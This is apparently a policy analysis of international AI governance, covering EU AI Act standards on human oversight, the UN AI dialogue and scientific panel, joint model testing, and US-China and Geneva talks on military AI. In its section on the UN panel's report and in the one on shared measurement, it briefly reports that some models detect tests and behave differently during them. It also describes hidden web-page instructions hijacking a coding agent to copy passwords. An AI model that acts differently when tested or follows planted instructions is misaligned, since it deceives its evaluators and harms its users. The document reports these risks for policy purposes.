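Deciding how well a system must perform is harder, even for a measure that sounds as technical as accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes how the AI Act leaves this decision to standards and benchmarks. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. Program A wrongly rejects 30 suitable people and passes 50 unsuitable ones. Program B wrongly rejects only 10 suitable people but passes 170 unsuitable ones. A makes 80 mistakes and is 92% accurate, while B makes 180 and is 82% accurate. A busy employer would probably prefer A, but A is three times as likely to wrongly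 reject a suitable applicant. A committee that set a minimum accuracy of 90% would favor the employer, perhaps without realizing it.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) traces this difficulty to the Act's mixture of product safety law and fundamental rights. Experts can agree on how hot a kettle's handle may get, because heat burns everyone in much the same way. Applying fundamental rights, however, usually requires judging whether an interference is proportionate to its purpose. A standard for hiring programs cannot set one acceptable gap between men's and women's rejection rates for every job, because a court may have to ask why the employer uses a criterion that rejects more women and whether a less harmful one would do.

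The same paper suggests that the best protection against automation bias might be to test each oversight arrangement for it. It predicted that legislators and standards bodies would be reluctant to adopt such an expensive requirement, but the August 2026 draft encouragingly has a clause on testing for automation bias. A committee could usefully prescribe how to run such a test. Legislators and courts should decide whether catching 60% of planted errors is enough, based on what happens to the people affected by the other 40%.

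A strong oversight standard also faces an institutional obstacle. In its reply to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman, the European Commission described the checklist it uses to review standards. One item is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not an operator's competence or resources. But how many mistakes a recruiter finds depends strongly on how many files her employer gives her, which is a matter of resources.

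Providers could partly address this problem in their instructions. The AI Act requires organisations to use high-risk systems according to those instructions, so a provider could specify that one recruiter should review no more than 60 files a day. But the provider might then lose customers to a competitor with more relaxed instructions, which is a good reason for the standard to cover workload.

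Democratic control over the committee's work is indirect. The Commission sends observers, reviews the final text and can refuse to cite it, but it told the ombudsman that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. The European Parliament and member states can formally object after the Commission cites a standard. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The Commission could also write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, although it had no plans to do so when it replied to the ombudsman.

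The inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The group wanted the committee to publish its minutes and working documents because the committee's standards would have legal effects. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission answered that the ruling does not apply to drafts because they are not yet law. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on November 25 without finding maladministration.

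The Commission's legal argument is plausible, but it means that the public's right to see a rule is strongest only after experts have finished writing it. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) observes that standards bodies have tended to confine questions of rights and ethics to technical reports that impose no requirements, partly because people doubt these bodies' democratic legitimacy. That restraint was sensible when parliaments dealt with rights elsewhere, but it is harder to maintain when a law about rights depends on standards for its details.

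### Crosswalks

Companies that sell in several countries must often answer similar questions under different frameworks. A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. In October 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's media and technology regulator published a crosswalk between NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk and Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework. Japan has since matched its guidelines for businesses to the NIST framework.

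A table matching American AI guidance to Singapore's might pair NIST's recommendation to define and document human oversight with Singapore's questions about who can intervene in a system. A firm that has written an oversight plan for an American customer can then find where to use it in Singapore. This saves the firm time, and neither government has to change its rules or trust the other's officials.

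A crosswalk between two frameworks matches requirements that deal with the same subject, even if one is stricter than the other. It may put a requirement to name an overseer in the same row as a requirement for evidence that the overseer catches mistakes. Evidence for the stricter requirement will usually satisfy the weaker one, but a firm that assumes the reverse could fail to comply.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, covers much of the same ground as Article 17 of the AI Act, and many companies hoped their certificates would count in Europe. The Commission concluded that the standard was unsuitable because its aims and its understanding of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's. International management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health,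 safety and rights. For example, a firm could manage the risk of losing a lawsuit by insuring against it, but this would not help a rejected job applicant. However, ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for firms to assess effects on individuals and society, so the gap is narrower than this example suggests.

CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286, whose draft had an annex matching it to ISO/IEC 42001. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can use the annex to see which of its procedures it can keep. A similar link between European and international standards may be possible for human oversight. An international draft, published in Germany as DIN's *Information technology* (2025), gives guidance on human oversight of AI. Agreements between European and international standards bodies let Europe adopt international texts where they fit EU law. Guidance would probably be too loose to give a presumption of conformity,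 but companies in different regions could at least use it to adopt the same terms and test methods.

### Accepting a test and accepting a rule

Mutual recognition goes further than a crosswalk because it commits a government to accepting something from abroad, which may be only test results. Under an agreement in force since 2002, approved Japanese bodies can check certain radio and electrical equipment against EU rules, and European authorities accept the results. A Japanese manufacturer does not have to use a European laboratory, but its product must still meet European requirements.

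A government can also accept another country's rule. Since 1998 shops in New Zealand have been able to sell most goods that are legal in Australia, and vice versa, even if the goods do not meet local requirements. EU countries do something similar where they have no common rules. In 1979 the EU's highest court held that West Germany could not keep out cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur, for containing less alcohol than German law required.

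Accepting foreign test results requires confidence that the testing body is competent and honest, while accepting foreign rules also requires agreement that they protect people well enough. For human oversight, the EU would have to decide, for instance, that voluntary Japanese guidelines protect people as well as the legal duties in Article 14, which would be hard to explain to European job applicants.

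Article 39 of the AI Act provides only for accepting tests done by foreign assessment bodies. A foreign body may do the work of a European one if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements for assessment bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. It would check AI systems against the European rules, whatever the law in its own country.

The article will have a narrow effect because most high-risk uses do not require outside assessment. The provider itself carries out the conformity assessment, which shows that a system meets the legal requirements, and signs the result. Of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, only biometrics currently involves outside bodies. These bodies also assess AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. No independent body issues a European certificate for hiring programs, so a foreign government could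 recognise only the company's own declaration.

Political disputes can also interrupt mutual recognition even when nobody doubts the tests. Switzerland and the EU had long accepted each other's assessments of medical devices. In May 2021 the Swiss government ended talks on a broader agreement with the EU, and the EU did not update the arrangement when its new rules for medical devices took effect that month. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel products, although their devices were no less safe.

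### A CV-screening program in three markets

Suppose a Canadian firm has a program that ranks job applications, and recruiters normally read only the top fifth. The firm wants to start selling it in the EU, South Korea and Japan in early 2028.

In the EU, the program will be classed as high-risk. The firm must assess it, keep technical documents, sign a declaration of conformity, register the program in an EU database and appoint a representative there. In South Korea, hiring is among the uses that can count as high-impact, and the firm can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its program does count. If so, the firm needs a risk management plan, human supervision, records, and a plan for explaining results as far as technically possible. The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, or less than €20,000. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties and requires no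 approval, and the government's guidelines for businesses are voluntary. Privacy and employment law still apply in all three places.

| Evidence | What the firm can reuse | What it must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, override and stop functions | Most of the test results | Checks on the translated version |
| Risk assessment | Analysis of the program itself | Analysis of local uses and harms |
| Accuracy and bias tests | The method | Tests on local applications |
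| Tests of recruiters | The method and planted errors, adapted | Tests with local staff and workloads |
| Notices and registration | Very little | Documents for each country |

The bias tests show why local work is necessary, since even an excellent European test could miss problems specific to South Korea or Japan. Most South Korean men interrupt their careers for a year and a half or more to do military service. A program trained on Canadian applications might mark them down for the gap, or a hasty correction might disadvantage women. In Japan, where large companies hire many graduates straight from university each spring, a program could misjudge someone who started a few years later.

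Results from tests of human overseers also transfer poorly between workplaces. Suppose that in a test in Dublin, recruiters who review 40 files a day find 30 of 50 planted errors. An employer in Seoul that gives each recruiter 400 files a day cannot expect the same result. It can still use the Dublin test as a template, which is cheaper than designing a new one and makes the two offices easier to compare.

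The firm might also pass all its tests of the override function and still leave most applicants without human oversight. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the recruiter reads 200 applications but never sees the other 800, which include 30 from suitable people. She cannot use the override button to help those 30 because she does not know they are there. If the employer had her read a random 80 of the 800, she would find about three of them, enough to suggest that the program was missing good candidates. The firm can build random sampling into the program, but the employer has to pay someone to read the sample.

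A certificate also cannot establish whether the ranking is fair. A program that rewards uninterrupted careers will tend to favour men over women who took time off to raise children. Some courts would call this discrimination, even though some employers would see it as rewarding experience. The answer may differ between the three markets even if the program, the test results and the recruiters' behaviour are identical.

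A certificate also does not give a rejected applicant a way to complain. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and, where it permits them, generally entitles the people affected to human intervention. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A job applicant ranked too low for any recruiter to see could make a similar argument about the ranking. South Korean privacy law lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, or ask for an explanation, but an employer may reply that the decision was not fully automated because a recruiter took part. Japanese privacy law has no general equivalent, so an applicant there who wants a person to look at her file may have to rely on the employer's goodwill.

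## The United Nations dialogue and shared scientific assessment

Countries with small markets cannot spread their AI rules through trade as the EU can, but in the UN General Assembly they each have one vote, the same as China or the United States. In 2025 the Assembly set up two AI bodies, neither of which can make rules: a yearly meeting where governments and others can talk, and a panel of scientists to tell them what the evidence shows.

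### What the General Assembly set up

The UN General Assembly created both bodies through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on August 26, 2025.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York. Its topics include safety, capacity gaps, the compatibility of different rules, human rights, and "robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems". Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. The mandates of the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI exclude military AI.

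Two days is a short time for a dialogue among 193 countries. If each spoke for three minutes, the speeches alone would take almost ten hours. At the first session, the organisers switched off microphones when speakers ran over, but still had to apologise to governments that never got a turn.

The scientific panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel could report how often doctors miss an AI system's mistakes, but it should not tell hospitals to have two doctors check each scan. It has no power to demand data from companies or to test their models.

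The Dialogue's next session, in New York on May 3–4, 2027, has a harder task. The co-chairs must consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The resolution doesn't specify how governments should reach agreement or what happens if they fail. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the Dialogue and the panel. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the two bodies continue.

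### The first session

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The higher figure may include people who registered but did not attend. On either count, participation was far broader than the G7 or the Council of Europe can offer.

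The discussions had four themes:

- the opportunities and wider effects of AI
- gaps between countries in access and capacity
- safe and trustworthy AI, including compatible rules
- human rights, which the United Nations grouped with transparency, accountability and human oversight

IT-Online (2026) reported that the organisers held six months of consultations before the session and received over 1,500 written submissions. Among governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, only governments ranked capacity-building first.

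Some governments probably care more about getting AI than about controlling it, but a government also needs capacity to oversee AI. A regulator cannot check a benefits program for bias without engineers, data and access to the software. Malawi's minister complained that his country lacked the scale of richer ones yet had to meet the same high standards. Indonesia's minister asked for "capacity before compliance".

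"Capacity" can mean different things, though. A new data centre might help a country's companies build AI but leave its regulator understaffed. The UN's own capacity-building efforts are scattered. In the closing sessions, transcribed in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies and said that only 87 involved more than one body. Secretary-General António Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power, but it would rely on voluntary contributions.

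The co-chairs published their 18-page summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw governments and others converging. These are the promise of AI for development, the need to close gaps between countries, respect for human rights and especially the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Human oversight is not on the list, although it was part of one of the dialogue's four themes.

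Two diplomats wrote this summary, and no government had to vote for it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country makes the process legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the minimum that every country will accept.

### What governments said about rights and oversight

An EJIL: Talk! analysis of the national and group statements found no mention of human rights in those of Türkiye, Japan or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. But the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human-centred AI grounded in international human rights law. The analysis concludes that countries disagree on whether an approach based on human rights is needed.

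The Group of 77 (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and describes human oversight as essential, but never mentions human rights. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) puts people's dignity and rights at the centre but does not mention human oversight, even though the EU has written the most detailed law on it.

The table adds several governments' statements as their representatives delivered them, using the UN's automatic transcripts for all but the first two rows.

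| Speaker | Human rights and democracy | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI grounded in human rights law | Not mentioned |
| Group of 77 and China | Not mentioned | Essential |
| China | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| United States | "Liberty" and "self-government", but not human rights | Not mentioned |
| India | Uphold human rights | Preserve human oversight |
| Indonesia | Human rights at the heart of AI governance | "Meaningful human oversight" |
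| Pakistan | Not mentioned | Three separate forms |
| Estonia | Protect democracy and the rule of law | People should know who is responsible for decisions |

A speech that leaves out human rights is weak evidence that a government opposes them. Uruguay read out the Group of 77's statement, which did not mention human rights, but it did mention them in its own. The group has more than 130 members, and its statements contain only what all of them will accept. Britain did not mention human rights either, but both Britain and Japan belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights on the internet. Switzerland told the meeting on the coalition's behalf that AI governance must rest on human rights law. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also lists privacy violations among the risks of AI, which is a human rights concern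 even though it is not labelled as one.

Some omissions, including China's, do reflect a consistent position. China's minister said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI regardless of their "social system". The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, for which Zambia spoke, wants AI suppliers to obey the laws of every country where people use their products. This would help voters in democracies govern the AI they use, but it would also require foreign suppliers to have their chatbots help enforce any ban on criticizing a country's leaders.

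Governments that endorsed human oversight meant different things by it. In the opening session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres said that in justice, healthcare and policing, machines can inform but "humans must decide and answer". El Salvador's vice president likewise spoke of decisions that affect fundamental rights. Both were referring to oversight of individual decisions. Experiments have found that people overseeing such decisions often miss a machine's errors or add their own. Eswatini's prime minister was referring to AI development as a whole, and said that AI systems must not determine their own growth outside clear human authority.

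Pakistan's minister described her country's policy on human oversight with unusual precision. The policy requires that AI support human decisions without replacing them ("human in the loop"), that oversight be built into the system ("human on the loop"), and that people keep ultimate legal responsibility ("human in command"). The last requirement settles whom a court can blame, but it does not ensure that the person had the time or power to prevent the harm.

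Few speakers mentioned democracy. Estonia's president did, calling for shared standards and cooperation "among democratic partners" while his country's ambassador was co-chairing a forum open to everyone. Estonia may well want both, but an agreement among democracies would leave out many of the governments present. Human rights are easier than democracy to include in a universal text, as Eswatini's example shows. Its prime minister, speaking on behalf of a king who holds supreme power, called for auditable rules, remedies that people can use and AI that respects human rights, but he could hardly have called for AI governance by elected governments.

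### The American objection

The United States came out against all multilateral AI governance initiatives at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke for the United States, and NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that his delegation objected mainly to centralised governance of AI.

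The Dialogue has no central authority for the United States to reject, and the country sent a representative to Geneva. She argued that industry, unlike government, knows where AI is heading, so voluntary cooperation between them is "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges. She also offered to share American AI with partner countries.

The concern about speed is fair, because the UN took almost two years to get from agreeing on a dialogue to holding one, and in that time AI models went from answering questions to working for hours on their own. But if governments know less than companies about what is being built, they have good reason to require companies to tell them. Voluntary cooperation also does little for a government such as Malawi's, which has little to offer an American company in return for access to a model.

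### What the scientific panel reported

The panel presented its preliminary report on the first morning. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members wrote the report in about six weeks and included only what all 40 could accept. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern".

Bengio said there are still no known technical guarantees that an AI system will follow human instructions, norms or laws. Other members explained why compliance is getting harder to check. There is no established way to monitor every step when AI agents pass work to one another, or to trace a claim back to its source. Some models can also detect tests and behave differently during them, so a model that refuses to leak data in a test might still leak it when used in an office.

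Agents can also come under someone else's control. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to install a tool, and the web page it reads contains hidden instructions to copy her passwords. The agent may follow those instructions. According to the panel, some studies of such attacks on deployed coding agents have recorded success rates of up to 84%. Human control therefore has to include protection against other people taking over an agent.

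Verifying safety depends largely on what developers choose to reveal, which limits both the panel and the governments it advises. The panel can summarise published research, but, as Ressa told the companies, they have far more evidence that outsiders cannot see.

On democracy, the panel reported that people found false claims written by AI as persuasive as true ones and could not tell them apart. Smaller models can be adjusted to persuade as well as large ones, so propaganda does not require a frontier laboratory. In 2024, 38 countries documented cases of AI impersonating public officials. The panel also said that once everyone knows convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine video of himself as fake.

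These findings are stronger grounds for concern than for prediction. Rita Orji, the Nigerian computer scientist who presented them, said that all existing studies measure short-term effects and come from a few countries and languages. A person who agrees with a chatbot at the end of an experiment may have changed her mind back by election day. Researchers have also studied the most exposed people the least.

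Orji argued that harm comes mainly from design choices, such as which posts an algorithm promotes, so governance must address those choices and not only remove individual posts. This argument is useful, and it comes close to a recommendation. Bengio was more open about making one. He noted that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, then gave his own opinion that the current path is dangerous and that governments "need to wake up".

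### How independent the panel is

Appointing the panel was more contentious than creating it. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, answered that the UN Charter commits member states to solving international problems together. The Charter supports discussion and research, but it gives the panel no authority over anyone.

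The European Union had a different concern. It called it "critical" that the panel work free of any external pressure or influence. The resolution gives some protection:

- The Secretary-General chooses the candidates through an open call, and the Assembly appoints them.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.
- Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and keep doing so after their appointment.

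But governments can nominate candidates for the panel, and the Secretary-General must give their nominations "due consideration". Some members come from the AI industry. The resolution also asks companies and others to donate to the panel and the Dialogue, and these donations must be public. Disclosure is much better than secrecy, but an AI company could still help pay for an assessment of its own products.

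National loyalties may matter too. Song Haitao of China, presenting a working group's findings on how to measure AI governance, said his country, working with the UN, had been able to "empower developing countries". Readers could reasonably ask whether that was a scientific finding. One sentence in a speech does not show that the report is biased, and the text also needed the acceptance of 39 other people.

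At the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary of each report line by line, which lets them weaken sentences but makes it harder for them to disown the result. The AI panel's members approve their own text, and governments can give their views only in meetings with the co-chairs, held up to twice a year. This gives the scientists more freedom, but it also lets governments ignore the findings, since they never agreed to them.

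Each country can have at most two members, so the United States and China, where most of the leading AI laboratories are, can hold at most four of the panel's 40 seats between them. This limit makes the panel more representative of the people AI affects, but may leave it with fewer members who know how the newest models work.

### Joint reports and joint tests

A separate group already produces a similar assessment. Governments at the 2023 AI summit in Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Roughly 100 experts contributed to each. About 30 governments, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated people to an advisory panel.

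The *Safety Report* mainly covers the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also deals with jobs, farming, languages, schools and the environment. Neither recommends policies. When the two groups of scientists reach the same conclusion, that should make it more convincing, but less so than if they didn't share a chair and draw on much of the same research. The UN report's main advantage is political, because a minister from a country that had no part in the summits can cite it as the work of a body her own government helped create.

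Other governments test models together through AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and evaluate advanced models. In November 2024 the institutes and similar offices of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed an international network. In December 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had by then dropped the word "safety" from their own institutes' names, and members can work on measurement without agreeing on how strictly to regulate AI. China is not a member. Germany told the Geneva meeting that it would set up an institute to evaluate advanced systems and connect it to international networks.

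The network's joint exercises have aimed more to improve tests than to rank models. In one, members tried to get harmful answers from two models, using more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. How well the models' safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm. A second AI model graded the answers less reliably in some languages than in others, so people had to check its grades. In July 2025 members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

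The UN panel's report gives a good example of why the language used to test an AI system matters. A machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, wrongly told a patient that she had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics. A test in English would not reveal this error to a hospital there.

### What shared measurement can settle

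Countries with different laws can use the same test. Suppose Arden and Belmar, the two imaginary countries, want to know whether an AI agent that answers patients' emails will reveal someone else's medical records. A joint team tries to trick the agent 500 times and succeeds 15 times, or 3%. Arden's law allows a rate of up to 5% for a system with a human reviewer, while Belmar's allows 1%. Arden approves the agent and Belmar rejects it, and neither has to repeat the test.

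This works only if they agree on what counts as a leak. If the agent revealed a patient's initials and age in another 25 attempts, a laboratory that counts partial leaks would report 40 leaks in 500 attempts, or 8%, and Arden would reject the agent as well. The number of attempts matters too, and countries that share the work can run more of them. With 15 leaks in 500 attempts, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 5%. With three leaks in 100 attempts, the result would still be 3%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 8%.

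A shared test can also mislead all its users at once. The panel warned that models memorise the answers to public tests during training, so members of a network have to keep some questions secret, which is harder when ten governments have copies. If a model behaves well only when it recognises the joint test, all ten will wrongly trust it. Some national tests that differ from the common one would therefore be useful, even if they cost more.

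As with technical standards, the testers cannot settle how many leaks are acceptable. That depends on how much good the agent does, who suffers from a leak and whether patients have agreed to the risk. The 3% figure also doesn't measure whether the human reviewer in Arden would notice a leak in time, so the joint team would have to test that separately.

On political questions, governments may agree on what a test measured but disagree about which result is good. Suppose a joint test finds that a chatbot refuses to discuss a banned protest in 90% of attempts. Arden would call this censorship and ask the company to lower the figure. Belmar might say that the answers in the other 10% break its law.

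Measurement also requires access to the model, and Ressa told the ministers in Geneva that most of their countries cannot yet test or audit these systems. Kenya was the only African country among the network's founders. A health ministry in Eritrea can read what the network publishes, but it has no say in whether the next test includes Tigrinya.

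## Agreements on human control of weapons and warnings of AI incidents

The UN's AI dialogue does not cover military AI, so governments deal with it elsewhere. The United States and China have made promises about it at meetings between their leaders, and countries have argued about autonomous weapons for years at a separate conference in Geneva. Diplomats in these talks usually speak of "human control" instead of oversight. By human control, they generally mean that a person must take or approve a decision. In 2026 the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

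### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge is not a treaty, but both governments included it in their published summaries of the meeting, so anyone can cite it to either side.

The pledge covers only the decision, not the information behind it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system replaced an officer like Petrov and warned a president that missiles would land in 12 minutes, the president would still decide whether to fire back. The government would still be keeping its pledge, even though nobody had questioned the alarm. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States went further and promised human involvement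 in the steps critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

The United States and China reached the next agreement in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xi then visited Washington. The White House fact sheet on the visit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

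China's Foreign Ministry published its own one-page statement. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, the statement confirmed the incident mechanism and a November dialogue on AI, and added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The two governments' written accounts match on the main points, though neither gives much detail.

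The evidence for the third agreement is weaker. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him putting the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
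- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

Under the first version, a person would help choose which truck a drone attacks. Under the last, a general could order an offensive and let AI choose every target for the following month. Bessent did not say which version the leaders meant, and they may not have discussed the difference.

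The Chinese accounts do not mention military decisions. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's fuller Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), has the same sentence and adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". Xi used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, although the White House had announced in September that both leaders would stop using that term.

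Governments often leave things out of these summaries, so the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong. But Beijing published the nuclear pledge in 2024, which suggests that it was less willing to commit itself this time, or that the conversation in Shenzhen was looser than he implied. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

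| Date | Published by | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Both governments | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Both governments | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents |
| November 19, 2026 | China | None; Xi calls for AI to stay under human control |
| November 20, 2026 | Bessent, in an interview | Human involvement in military decisions, or in major ones |

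At the same talks in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, which Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts with Xi's call for human control. The American position is consistent if the administration sees the military pledge as a promise about how two armies behave rather than a rule for companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a similar distinction in September when he wrote that the US supported dialogue with China but that this dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Washington will therefore talk to Beijing about human control, but it does not want an institution that could ask either country to prove that humans are in control.

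### What each side means by control

The Chinese word for controllability, 可控, has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years. Rebecca Arcesati explained in the DigiChina collection that, besides political control, it can refer to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. An American model that obeyed every instruction could still count as uncontrollable in the sense of not being domestic, because the US government could cut off access to it.

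A different word, 失控, means loss of control. Xi had raised it at a meeting of the party leadership in January 2026 when discussing future technologies in general. Arcesati believes that Xi's July speech in Shanghai was his first known application of it to AI specifically. She is unsure whether China's leaders share many Western safety researchers' worry that a very capable system might pursue goals of its own. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay that leaned towards a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

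When Xi asks for AI to stay under human control, he could therefore mean that people can switch it off, that the party can correct what it tells citizens, or that China does not depend on foreigners for it. An American negotiator can agree to the first meaning without accepting the other two, but the sentence in the Chinese summary does not distinguish between them.

China was more specific about weapons in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, which listed five features of the autonomous weapons it wanted to ban. They are lethal, no human intervenes at any point in their operation, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five features to fall under the ban, an army could avoid the ban by adding a way to stop the weapon after launch. China could then support the ban and still build nearly all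 the autonomous weapons an army would want.

American policy uses the word "judgment" more than "control". The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. Some defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

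"Appropriate" has no fixed minimum. Suppose a commander sends 40 drones to look for enemy vehicles, and over two hours they find and attack 30. A person could approve each attack, or the commander could limit the drones to tanks within a certain area and let them choose targets, or simply order the launch. The Pentagon could find any of these appropriate in some circumstances. All three would also satisfy Bessent's last version of the Shenzhen pledge, and China's 2018 definition would allow all three if someone could call the drones back.

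There are reasonable arguments for a flexible standard. A ship attacked by 20 missiles may have seconds to respond, and requiring a sailor to approve each shot could get everyone on board killed. Shooting down missiles over open sea also puts few civilians at risk. The case for letting a machine choose its targets is much weaker when it attacks vehicles in a town, where more civilians are at risk and a bus can look like a troop carrier.

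### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts, open to all the treaty's parties, has met since 2017. Its 2025 draft text covers weapons that identify or select targets and attack them without human intervention in those tasks. The draft would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting the kinds of target and the area and length of an operation.

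The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise in a long dispute over wording. Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Supporters consider control meaningful if the person using a weapon understands how it will behave where it is used, has enough time and information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and can intervene. The United States objects that control is only a means of using force lawfully and as intended, and that a more automated weapon may sometimes hit fewer civilians than one that a frightened soldier aims by hand.

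The American objection has merit, but it leaves each army to judge its own weapons by a standard that outsiders cannot apply. "Meaningful" is also vague. Limits on area and time are more useful than the words "meaningful" or "appropriate", because investigators could sometimes establish that a drone attacked something 30 kilometres outside its permitted zone, but could not tell from the wreckage whether anyone had exercised appropriate judgement.

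In November 2026 the treaty's 128 parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' work. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a treaty within a year. But the conference decides by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

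Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank during the week:

1. A clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", which would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. At about two on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
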